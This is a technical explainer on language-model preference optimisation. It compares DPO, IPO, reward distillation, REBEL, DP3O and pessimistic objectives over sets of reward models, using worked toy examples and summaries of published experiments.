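If the reward model is trained by maximum likelihood on one-sided labels, its margins also tend towards infinity as training continues, unless the developer stops early or regularises the model. Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model is easier to regularise than a policy, and cite earlier findings that it is also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward.

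Distillation also lets a small policy learn from a larger reward model, because the reward model is needed only to score the training data and users run only the policy. In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model, so the two have the same size.

However, a small policy may be unable to match the scores, which violates the assumption that the policy is unrestricted. In the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues, the policy can raise the first response's probability only by lowering that of the best response. Distillation can then end exactly where DPO did with unlimited labels. If nearly all scored pairs consist of the first and third responses, the best response again loses most of its probability, even though every score is correct.

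### IPO as a fixed target

IPO, which appeared earlier as a method with a bounded margin, uses the loss

( log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − t )²,

where t is a positive constant. Distillation reduces to this loss if the preferred response in each pair gets a reward of 1 and the rejected response a reward of 0. The target margin is then always 1, and (1 − m)² equals β² times the IPO loss with t = 1/β. The factor β² does not move the minimum. Fisch and colleagues therefore describe Theorem 1 as a strict generalisation of IPO.

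The two losses match on each pair, but giving the winner a reward of 1 and the loser 0 may not give each response a fixed reward. If response b loses to a and beats c, it gets 0 in the first pair and 1 in the second. Theorem 1 does not cover such a dataset, because it applies only to rewards that depend on the prompt and the response alone.

Fisch and colleagues give an example in which this inconsistency matters. With β = 1, t = 1 and labels that rank a above b and b above c, IPO sets both margins to 1, which puts a and c 2 apart. If a third label ranks a above c, IPO pulls that margin towards 1 as well. The best compromise shrinks the two smaller margins to 2/3 and the distance between a and c to 4/3, so more evidence that a is better than c brings them closer together. Distillation from fixed scores avoids this because the score differences, 0.5 between a and b and 0.5 between b and c,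 already add up to the difference of 1 between a and c.

### Finite ratios, and how large they can be

Proposition 6 of Fisch and colleagues gives the optimum for a single pair. It holds the preferred response's probability fixed and finds the probability of the rejected response that minimises the loss. Setting m equal to Δr and solving gives

π(y_l | x) = π(y_w | x) × [π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] × exp(−Δr/β),

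unless this exceeds 1 − π(y_w | x), the most that the rejected response can have. In that case the optimum is 1 − π(y_w | x). With π(a) fixed at 0.45 in the toy case, the best value for π(b) is 0.273. DPO with one label for a would push π(b) to zero.

Under distillation, β determines where training ends, whereas under DPO with one label per pair it affects only how fast the margin diverges. Distillation changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of exp(Δr/β) relative to the reference. For a reward difference of 3 at β = 0.1, the factor is e^30, or about 10 trillion. The ratio is still finite, but in practice the model would never generate the rejected response.

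A finite target helps most when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. In the earlier example with a coordinate for agreement, training a model to answer "No" instead of "Never" raised the score of "Yes" by 2 for each unit of movement. Suppose a reward model scores "No" 0.1 above "Never". With β = 1, distillation stops after 0.1 units and raises the score of "Yes" by only 0.2, whereas DPO has no stopping point. With β = 0.1, distillation moves 1 unit and raises the score of "Yes" by 2.

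### When some responses have no score

Proposition 6 fixes the ratio of two probabilities and takes the value of one of them as given. In Theorem 1, data support determines that value. To see what happens without data support, suppose the dataset contains only the pair (a, b), with β = 1 and correct scores.

The loss is then zero whenever π(a)/π(b) equals e^0.5, or about 1.65. The RLHF optimum (0.592, 0.359, 0.048) meets this condition. The policy (0.00622, 0.00378, 0.99) also meets it, up to rounding, with a loss of about 0.000004. It gives the worst response 99% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.008, compared with 0.675 for the untrained reference.

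Under the RLHF objective, the bad policy incurs a KL penalty of 2.22 and scores −2.22 in total, far below the optimum's 0.725. But the distillation loss has no separate KL penalty. It reproduces the penalty's effect only through the margins, and no scored pair contains c. Distillation therefore removes the infinite margins but does not stop probability from moving to unseen responses. A forward-KL term can prevent this shift, although Fisch and colleagues introduce it to allow for uncertainty about which reward model is right.

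As with DPO, training may never reach the bad minimum. If each response has its own softmax score, gradient descent from the reference raises a's score by 0.25, lowers b's by 0.25 and leaves c's unchanged. The resulting probabilities are (0.562, 0.341, 0.097), with an expected reward of 0.732, which is higher than the reference's and close to the optimum's 0.772.

This protection is lost when responses share tokens. In the bag-of-words example, the implicit margin between "a b" and "a c" is 2βτ, so distillation stops at τ = Δr/(2β). Suppose the reward model scores "a b" one point higher. At β = 1, training stops at τ = 0.5, where the probability of "a b" has risen from 0.111 to 0.156. At β = 0.1, it stops at τ = 5, where the margin is still correct but the probability of "a b" has fallen to 0.007, and "b b", which has no score, has nearly all the probability.

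### Independent origins of the loss

Other groups reached the same squared loss in 2024 by different routes. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li et al., 2024) starts from a common way of extending preference data, in which an SFT model generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the ranking. The ranking discards the scores, so two responses with nearly equal scores produce the same kind of label as two with very different scores.

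Their method, value-based calibration, keeps the scores. It is offline, like the version of Fisch and colleagues, but it divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. This is equivalent to giving each prompt its own KL weight, proportional to the standard deviation. In the toy case the standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.327, so the target margin between a and b rises from 0.5 to 1.53. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the target would still be 1.53. The division steadies training when the scale of the rewards varies between prompts, but it also treats a trivial choice like an important one.

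Mao and colleagues tested the method on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, generating 8 responses per prompt for dialogue and 16 for summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the DPO baseline on rankings from the same pipeline. With GPT-4 as judge, the method's wins over DPO exceeded its losses by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. The researchers attribute the larger gain on summaries to the reward model's higher accuracy there (73.3%, against 67.8% on dialogue), but two datasets are too few to confirm this.

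REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, is an online algorithm. In each round, the current policy π_t generates at least one of the two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores both, and the algorithm fits the policy to the difference in scores by regression. The loss has the same form as in distillation, with π_t in place of π_ref and a constant 1/η in place of β.

Because the reference moves, the pull towards the original model weakens each round. If every round finds its exact optimum, T rounds have the same effect as one round of distillation with β = 1/(Tη). With η = 1, the toy policy is (0.592, 0.359, 0.048) after one round and (0.993, 0.007, 0.00001) after ten. To stay near the original model, developers have to stop early or include a KL penalty in the reward.

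Fresh samples also supply the missing scores, because a policy that answers c 99% of the time will soon generate c in training, and the reward model will score it. If the other response in the pair is often a, each exact round at η = 1 multiplies the odds of a against c by e, so a becomes as likely as c after about five rounds.

Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not require an exact fit on every pair. They assume an average squared error of at most ε on the pairs that training samples, one response from π_t and the other from a distribution μ. After T rounds, the best policy so far falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

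√(1/T) + √(Cε),

where C is the largest value of π*(y | x)/μ(y | x). C measures coverage. If μ never produces a response that π* uses, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

The REBEL experiments separate the effect of fresh samples from that of scores. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones 53.7% of the time. An online version of DPO, which turned the reward model's scores into labels, reached 63.1%. REBEL, which used the score differences directly, reached 70.2%, compared with 67.4% for PPO. REBEL also needed less time and memory than PPO, though more than DPO.

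A second comparison is closer to offline distillation, because the first round of REBEL uses the starting model as its reference. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL on the same responses, the best and worst of five for each prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 44.9% and REBEL's was 48.3%. Without the correction, the rates were 41.6% and 41.8%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, DPO scored 34.0 and REBEL 34.5. When both methods train on the same responses and those responses differ widely in quality, the reward scores add little to the preference labels.

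Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) develop further online versions of distillation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* and prove that they converge faster than DPO when the rewards are noise-free, because training on scores avoids the randomness of preference labels. A reward model trained on human labels has already absorbed some of that randomness, so the advantage applies to the policy's training and not to the whole pipeline.

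*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents NVIDIA's approach of the same name as a framework that includes DPO, IPO, SimPO (a relative of DPO without a reference policy) and a form of the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE as special cases. Unlike value-based calibration and REBEL, which are single training methods, the framework lets researchers vary one design choice at a time, such as the objective, the number of responses per prompt, or whether the reward model is implicit or explicit.

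In *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (2025), Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda derived REBEL's loss in another way, using ratio matching, which fits a distribution through ratios of its probabilities so that the partition function cancels. They report that REBEL achieved twice the reward margin of DPO in offline training on a dialogue dataset, though a wider margin alone does not show that the responses improved.

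These derivations explain why the margins should match, but none of them requires measuring the mismatch with squared error. *Beyond RLHF* criticises REBEL on this point and proposes comparing preference probabilities instead. It converts the reward model's margin into a probability, σ(Δr), does the same with the policy's margin, and uses the KL divergence between the two as the loss. For the pair (a, b), the target is 62%, the share of annotators who would choose a, so the reward model is used in place of many annotators. The proposal also leaves π_ref out of the margin and adds a reverse-KL penalty to keep the policy near π_ref.

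The choice between squared error and KL divergence matters most for large margins. If the target is 5 and the policy's margin is 10, the squared error is 25, but the KL divergence is only 0.027 because the corresponding probabilities, 99.3% and 99.995%, are close. The measured differences on Reddit summaries were small. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 73.8% for the new loss and 71.0% for REBEL. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rates were 83.9% and 82.5%.

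## Why would a reward model trained on the same comparisons help?

Reward distillation adds a second model but no new human judgement, because the reward model trains on the same preference pairs that DPO would have used. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) explains the difficulty using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no transformation of a dataset can increase the information in it. Training a reward model is such a transformation, so if distillation helps, DPO must not be using all the information in the comparisons.

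A reward model could help by supplying finite targets, ranking unfamiliar responses more accurately, averaging out the randomness of single labels, or scoring responses that no annotator has compared.

### Finite targets

Under the DPO loss, a single label counts as certainty that annotators prefer y_w. Suppose a reward model instead puts the probability at 0.8. The loss with this soft target is

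−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m).

The loss is lowest when m equals the log-odds, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, as it is for a pair on which 80% of annotators agree.

| Margin m | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a target of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.000 |

The squared loss of reward distillation is smallest at the same margin, because a reward model that predicts an 80% chance that one response is preferred scores the two responses 1.39 apart.

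The reward model was also trained on only one label for this pair, but early stopping, often after a single pass through the data, keeps its predicted preference probability below 100%. Its parameters are shared across all pairs, so the labels on similar pairs affect its estimate for each one.

Conservative DPO (CDPO) gives DPO finite targets without a reward model by replacing every label with the same constant probability. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and later to judge the results. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies on 4,700 prompts and averaged two win rates, one against the SFT model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. CDPO with a target of 0.7 reached 54.7%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary DPO. A constant soft target therefore cannot explain a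 gain from distillation, and the target has to differ between close comparisons and clear ones.

A second experiment suggests that explicit reward models resist label noise better than DPO does. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a coin flip, then trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same 1.4-billion-parameter checkpoint for three passes over the data. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, so the policy had memorised the random labels. The reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. The researchers suggest the difference comes from the output layers, which have about 2,000 parameters in the reward model and 103 million in the policy. This may not be the full explanation, because the rest of the network is much larger than either output layer and is the same size in both models.

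### Ranking unfamiliar responses

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but they compute the reward differently. The explicit model applies a linear function to the hidden vector that summarises the prompt and the whole response, while the DPO policy's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). Researchers compare the two by accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

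Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets. The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one in only 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but in more than 90% on pairs from other datasets. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

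Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a less uniform pattern. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or a mathematics dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs, pairs that resembled the training data but used different wording or another language, and pairs from a different domain.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
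|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, while implicit ones did better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The earlier experiments of Lin and colleagues centred on chat, summaries and instruction following, where new data may differ from the training set more in wording than in subject. This could explain the explicit model's consistent lead in those experiments.

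The two models differ because a training step affects other responses differently in each. In the explicit model, a step that raises one response's reward also raises the reward of responses with similar hidden vectors, even if their words differ. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others that could fill the same position, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for single-token responses and fixed hidden vectors, each DPO step changes the scores of only the two tokens in the pair. The margin between two tokens outside the dataset therefore never changes, and the implicit model ranks them no better than chance.

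With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models rank responses poorly because they must also learn to write good ones, which is often harder than judging them. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. It could not generate a single valid route, so learning to judge routes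 did not require learning to generate them.

A model that ranks responses better does not necessarily write better ones. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss on four datasets. Offline policies learned from the fixed responses in the dataset, while online policies learned from their own fresh responses, ranked by a preference model trained on the same data. The online policies reached a higher peak quality on all four datasets. The offline policies classified preference pairs better but wrote worse responses, which counts against the hypothesis that they fell behind because they were poor classifiers. Across the experiments, classification accuracy had little correlation with response quality. A reward model's higher accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence that a policy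 distilled from it will improve.

### Less noise from single labels

Soft targets can also reduce the effect of chance in the labels. Suppose annotators choose y_w over y_l 80% of the time and the policy already has the correct margin of 1.39. A single label gives a loss of 0.223 with probability 0.8 and 1.609 with probability 0.2, for a mean of 0.500 and a standard deviation of 0.554. With the true probability as a soft target, the loss is always 0.500.

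Using a sampled label instead of the true preference probability p adds p(1 − p)m² to the variance of a pair's loss, where m is the policy's margin. This extra variance disappears only if annotators always agree or the margin is zero. It makes the average loss over a finite dataset a less reliable guide to which policy is best.

Zhang and colleagues build their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), on this argument. It trains the policy on the target

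α + (1 − α)p̂,

where p̂ is the reward model's probability that y_w wins and α sets the weight on the original label. For p̂ = 0.8, α = 0 gives a target margin of 1.39, α = 0.5 gives a target probability of 0.9 and a margin of 2.20, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. With α = 0, the loss compares preference probabilities as the one in *Beyond RLHF* does, but keeps π_ref in the margin.

Their analysis defines a policy's risk as its expected loss under the true preference probabilities. With high probability, the risk is at most the sum of three parts, leaving out constants and a smaller term:

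- the average DP3O loss on the n training pairs
- √(V log(|Π|/δ) / n), where V is the variance of that loss across pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails
- (1 − α) times the average error of p̂

Soft targets reduce V but add the reward model's error, which is absent when α = 1. They tighten the bound only if they reduce the variance term by more than this error adds. The variance term shrinks as n grows, but the error of a given reward model does not, so with enough labels the bound is tighter for DPO.

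The analysis treats the reward model as fixed, although in practice it trains on the same labels as the policy. A reward model that had memorised those labels would give every winner a probability near 1, making its soft targets nearly identical to the hard labels. The variance falls only if the reward model generalises from one pair to others.

The controlled experiment produced the following average win rates. Iterative DPO is an online method that uses the reward model to label the policy's own responses over three rounds. Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% or 45% of the labels in the noisy conditions.

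| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time on clean labels (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Reward distillation (d-DPO) | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so reward distillation's 1.3-point lead on clean labels could be chance. Its 6.2-point lead at 30% noise is much less likely to be chance, and it fits the variance argument. On clean labels, DP3O was 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. All methods used β = 0.05, which may have disadvantaged reward distillation because its target depends on the scale of the rewards.

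DP3O also did worse when its soft targets came from an implicit reward model than when they came from an explicit one. On larger models trained on UltraFeedback, the differences between DPO, reward distillation and DP3O were small. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 15.1%, 16.6% and 17.6% with Mistral-7B, and 18.2%, 17.3% and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B.

### Responses that nobody has labelled

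A reward model can score any response, including those the policy produces during training. Tang and colleagues found that offline training improved when the dataset's responses came from a distribution close to the starting policy's.

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh responses through coverage. They study policies that score each response by a weighted sum of its features, and they assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. They measure coverage with a number C, which is 1 when the samples come from the optimal policy and larger when the samples provide less information about the features that matter under that policy. A crude upper bound on C is e^(2r) for a policy at distance r from the optimum. The bound is 403 at r = 3, 20 at r = 1.5 and 2.7 at r = 0.5, so a batch of comparisons that brings the policy closer to the optimum also makes the next batch more informative.

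To reach an error of ε, on-policy DPO needs on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons, where C describes the worst coverage at the starting distance. Any method restricted to samples from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

This result assumes that each round brings new labels that follow the true preferences. When a reward model supplies the labels, the same argument shows fast convergence to the policy that is best according to the reward model, which may not be best for people. Kim and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation losses on practical alignment tasks. These losses did better than their offline versions and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds.

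*Beyond RLHF* gives a convergence guarantee for distillation from a finite dataset. It assumes a target policy π* whose probabilities, raised to a power γ, set the odds that annotators prefer one response to another. It also assumes that π* is among the candidate policies Π and that their rewards are bounded, which rules out infinite margins from the start. With high probability, the distilled policy then satisfies

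KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ constant × C_Π log(|Π|/δ) / (γ²n),

where C_Π measures how well the labelled responses cover those of π*. The error bound therefore halves when the number of comparisons doubles. Fitting the policy directly to the labels has exactly the same bound, so this theory finds no advantage in distillation on the original pairs.

The reward model helps if the policy trains on responses from a better-aligned model. The factor C_Π log|Π| then becomes C₀ log|Π| + C_R log|R|, where C₀ describes the coverage of the new responses, and C_R and |R| describe the set of candidate reward models. If C_Π = 20, C₀ = 5, C_R = 10, log|Π| = 100 and log|R| = 10, the factor falls from 2,000 to 600, because the labelled pairs now train only the reward model, which is easier to learn.

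A controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate these effects. Offline DPO won 63.3% of the time. Three rounds of DPO on fresh responses won 66.8% when the implicit reward labelled them and 72.7% when an explicit reward model did. Using the explicit model's probabilities as soft targets raised this to 74.3%. In this experiment, the choice of labeller mattered more than the fresh responses. However, the judge was also an explicit reward model, which may have favoured the explicit labeller.

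### When the reward model is wrong

Distillation passes the reward model's errors on to the policy. Suppose the true reward of a is 0.5 higher than that of b, but the reward model overrates b by 1 because b is longer. The target margin becomes −0.5, and the policy learns to favour b. Training on more scored pairs only makes the policy reproduce this error more exactly.

Training on fresh responses can lower the win rate when the reward model learned from noisy labels. With 45% of labels flipped, the win rate of iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third. The flips were random, but a reward model trained on those labels makes consistent mistakes, and each round trained the policy further on them.

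Only the argument from finite targets is unaffected by this objection, because it concerns the size of the margin and not its direction. At β = 1, the wrong target of −0.5 changes the odds between a and b by a factor of 1.65, while a single wrong label under DPO pushes them towards infinity. But IPO and CDPO also have finite targets, so this benefit does not require a reward model.

The other three arguments depend on how accurate the reward model is. One is that it ranks responses with smaller errors than the implicit reward does, which was true for reworded answers but not when chat-trained models judged mathematics and code. Another is that it lowers variance, which helps only while the reward model's error is smaller than the noise it removes. The third, that it can score new responses, is the most vulnerable to the reward model's errors, because the policy moves towards responses the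 reward model overrates and then trains on those inflated scores.

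## What does it mean to optimise for the worst reward model in a set?

Distillation from a single reward model passes that model's errors on to the policy, and the squared loss does not show which scores are wrong. In their second remedy, Fisch and colleagues replace the single model with a set S of reward models that are all plausible given the preference data. The policy must improve on the reference policy under whichever model in the set shows the least improvement.

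### The pessimistic objective

The pessimistic objective is to find the policy π that maximises

min over r in S of ( E_π[r(x, y)] − E_ref[r(x, y)] ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π averages over prompts and the policy's responses, and E_ref averages over prompts and the reference policy's responses. The difference between the two average rewards is the policy's gain under the reward model r. The last term, the reverse KL penalty from RLHF, does not depend on r, so the gain alone determines which member of S is worst.

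Each candidate policy is judged by its smallest gain under any reward model in S, minus the penalty, and the optimal policy is the one for which this value is highest. The worst reward model can therefore differ from one policy to the next. If S has only one member, the objective is the RLHF objective minus a constant.

Suppose the reference policy assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three responses, A, B and C, and β = 1. The set contains two reward models. Model 1 gives the responses rewards of 2, 0 and 1, and Model 2 gives them 0, 2 and 1, so the reference policy has an expected reward of 1 under both. Compared with the reference, the policy (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) has an expected reward 0.3 higher under Model 1 and 0.3 lower under Model 2. Model 2 is therefore the worst model for this policy, while Model 1 is the worst for the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

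The two models' rewards for each response add up to 2, so the two gains add up to zero for every policy. Any departure from the reference therefore has a worst-case gain of zero or less and also incurs a KL penalty, which makes the reference the best policy under the pessimistic objective.

### Why the objective subtracts the reference's reward

Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward matters when there are several reward models. Comparisons determine each model's rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and without the subtraction these arbitrary constants could affect which model counts as the worst. In ordinary RLHF, the subtraction would not change which policy is best, because the subtracted amount is the same for every policy.

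If Model 1 had assigned rewards of 12, 10 and 11, it would predict the same preferences as before, but its lowest reward would exceed Model 2's highest. Without the subtraction, Model 2 would then be the worst model for every policy, and the objective would return Model 2's own optimum, (0.090, 0.665, 0.245). On Model 1's original scale, that policy's expected reward is 0.42, well below the reference's 1. Adding 10 to Model 2's rewards instead would return Model 1's optimum, (0.665, 0.090, 0.245). An arbitrary constant would decide which model the policy follows. With the subtraction, the constant appears in both averages and cancels.

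Differences in scale remain after the subtraction. Doubling every reward in one model doubles the policy's gains and losses under that model, which makes it more likely to be the worst in the set whenever the policy loses reward under it. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss share a scale in principle, but a set that mixes different kinds of reward model would need rescaling first.

### What the objective guarantees

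If S contains a good proxy for the true reward, the policy's gain under that proxy is at least its worst-case gain, which is the minimum over all members of S. The reference policy scores exactly zero, so the best policy π scores at least zero. Its gain under every member of S is therefore at least β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative.

The guarantee also covers any weighted average of the members, because the gain under an average is the average of the gains. If S contains only an approximation of the true reward, whose margins differ from the true ones by at most ε for every pair of responses, the true gain is at least the worst-case gain minus ε.

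The toy case from earlier sections shows what optimising for the worst reward model protects against. For responses a, b and c, the reference probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, but the data cover only the pair (a, b). Distillation from a single model could reach zero loss while giving c, the worst response, a probability of 99%. Suppose instead that S contains every reward model that scores a 0.5 higher than b, whatever reward it assigns to c. Whether the policy raises or lowers c's probability, some model in S makes the loss arbitrarily large, by assigning c a low reward in the first case and a high reward in the second.

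The policy must therefore leave c at 0.10. It can still shift probability from b to a, and at β = 1 the optimum is (0.560, 0.340, 0.10). Its gain is 0.055 under every member of S, including the true reward, where the expected reward rises from 0.675 to 0.730. The RLHF optimum reaches 0.772, but finding it requires knowing that c is bad.

The guarantee holds on average over prompts. A policy that gains 3 on half the prompts and loses 1 on the other half has an average gain of 1, so it can satisfy the objective even though it gets worse on half of them.

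### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without collecting new data. A policy that maximises estimated reward may choose actions that look good only because the record contains too little evidence against them. Researchers therefore often evaluate a policy under the least favourable model consistent with the data, an approach known as pessimism.

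In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) extend pessimism to preference data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, and S consists of all weights within a certain distance of the estimate. The distance depends on the data, so S extends further in directions that the comparisons constrain less. The worst-case value of a policy is then exactly its estimated value minus a penalty that grows as the data cover the policy's responses less well.

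In a constructed problem with four possible responses, the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to fit that reward. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows.

Zhu and colleagues also subtract a fixed reference vector from the features. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the weight on the second feature but not the first, which both responses share. Without a reference vector, uncertainty about the first weight enters the penalty. With a regularisation constant of 0.01, the factor that multiplies the penalty is about 10 for the first response. Subtracting (1, 0) removes the shared feature and reduces the factor to about 1.

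Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to general reward functions, including neural networks. Their set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a chosen amount of the maximum. Like Fisch and colleagues' objective, their algorithm picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference distribution, but it has no KL penalty. They too subtract the reference's reward because comparisons constrain only differences in reward. The version of the algorithm in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also subtracts it.

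With high probability, the policy falls short of any target policy by at most

constant × κ C √(log(N/δ) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons, N measures the size of the class of reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The other two factors describe how informative the comparisons are:

- C measures coverage. It compares a reward function's error in the margin between the target's and the reference's responses with its typical error on the training pairs.
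- κ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the permitted range of rewards. It is about 5 if rewards span a range of 1 and about 150 if they span 5, because labels for lopsided pairs nearly always agree and so reveal little about the size of the margin.

If the target is the reference itself, C is zero, and the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution that produced the training responses as the reference.

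They also acknowledge that finding the best worst-case policy is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the constraint on the reward function with a penalty. Fisch and colleagues instead rewrite the problem with a forward-KL term.

### Worst for the policy or worst for each response

"Worst-case reward" can also mean the lowest reward that any model in the set assigns to each response. A developer can train on these response-level minimums as if they came from a single model, instead of finding the worst model for the policy as a whole. The two methods give different answers for A, B and C.

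| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest reward | Policy-level optimum | Response-level optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.212 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.212 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.576 |

At the policy level, all the rewards must come from the same model. No single model rates both A and B at 0, so moving to C does not improve the objective. The response-level minimum combines Model 2's score for A with Model 1's score for B, producing a reward function that matches neither model and ranks C highest.

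As a result, the guarantee does not hold for the response-level minimum. Measured by the lowest rewards, the response-level optimum improves on the reference by 0.24, from 0.333 to 0.576, but it gains nothing under either actual model.

The response-level optimum can even have a lower expected reward than the reference under every model in the set. Suppose both models give C a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. The response-level optimum still raises C's probability, to 0.55, and its expected reward is 0.945 under both models, compared with 0.967 for the reference. The policy-level optimum lowers C's probability slightly, to 0.31.

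The response-level minimum favours responses on which the models agree. A developer who worries about individual bad answers may accept a lower average in exchange for fewer risky responses. The minimum is also easy to implement, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, both need just one number per response. However, the constant for each prompt causes the same problem here, so the developer has to remove it from every model's scores before comparing them.

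### A case where the minimum rates every candidate zero

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give an example in which the response-level minimum provides no guidance. In their setting, every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). For each new prompt, the reference policy generates several candidates, and the learner has to pick a good one. If a fifth of the reference policy's responses are good, 24 candidates include at least one good response more than 99% of the time.

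The pessimistic learner considers every reward function that both fits the training data and rates at least one candidate as good. It scores each candidate by the lowest reward that any of these functions gives it. This works if the responses have a known order and every possible reward function rates responses as good up to some unknown cutoff. The earliest candidate is then good under every remaining function, so its lowest reward is 1.

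In the counterexample, each prompt has two possible responses, y₀ and y₁. On every prompt but one, y₀ is good and y₁ may be good or bad. On the remaining prompt, which the learner cannot identify in advance, the roles are reversed. For a prompt outside the training data, only y₀ is good under some of the remaining reward functions, and only y₁ is good under others. Both responses therefore have a minimum reward of zero, although always choosing y₀ would be wrong on at most one prompt. Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem by learning to predict which of two responses is good, comparing all the candidates in pairs and returning the one with the most wins.

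The policy-level objective would not find y₀ on new prompts either. The set includes reward functions under which both responses are good on every new prompt, so no policy can improve on the reference there under those functions. The objective therefore leaves the reference's probabilities unchanged there. This is consistent with its guarantee, which rules out doing worse than the reference on average but does not ensure a good response.

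The two methods give different results if the example is changed slightly. Suppose that exactly one response to each prompt is good, that there are 100 equally likely new prompts, and that the reference chooses between y₀ and y₁ at random. Any of these prompts could be the exception, so the response-level minimum is still zero for both responses on every prompt. At the policy level, always choosing y₀ gains 0.5 on at least 99 prompts and loses 0.5 on at most one, so the worst-case average gain is 0.49. With β = 0.1 the KL penalty is only 0.07, so this policy scores well above the reference under the policy-level objective.

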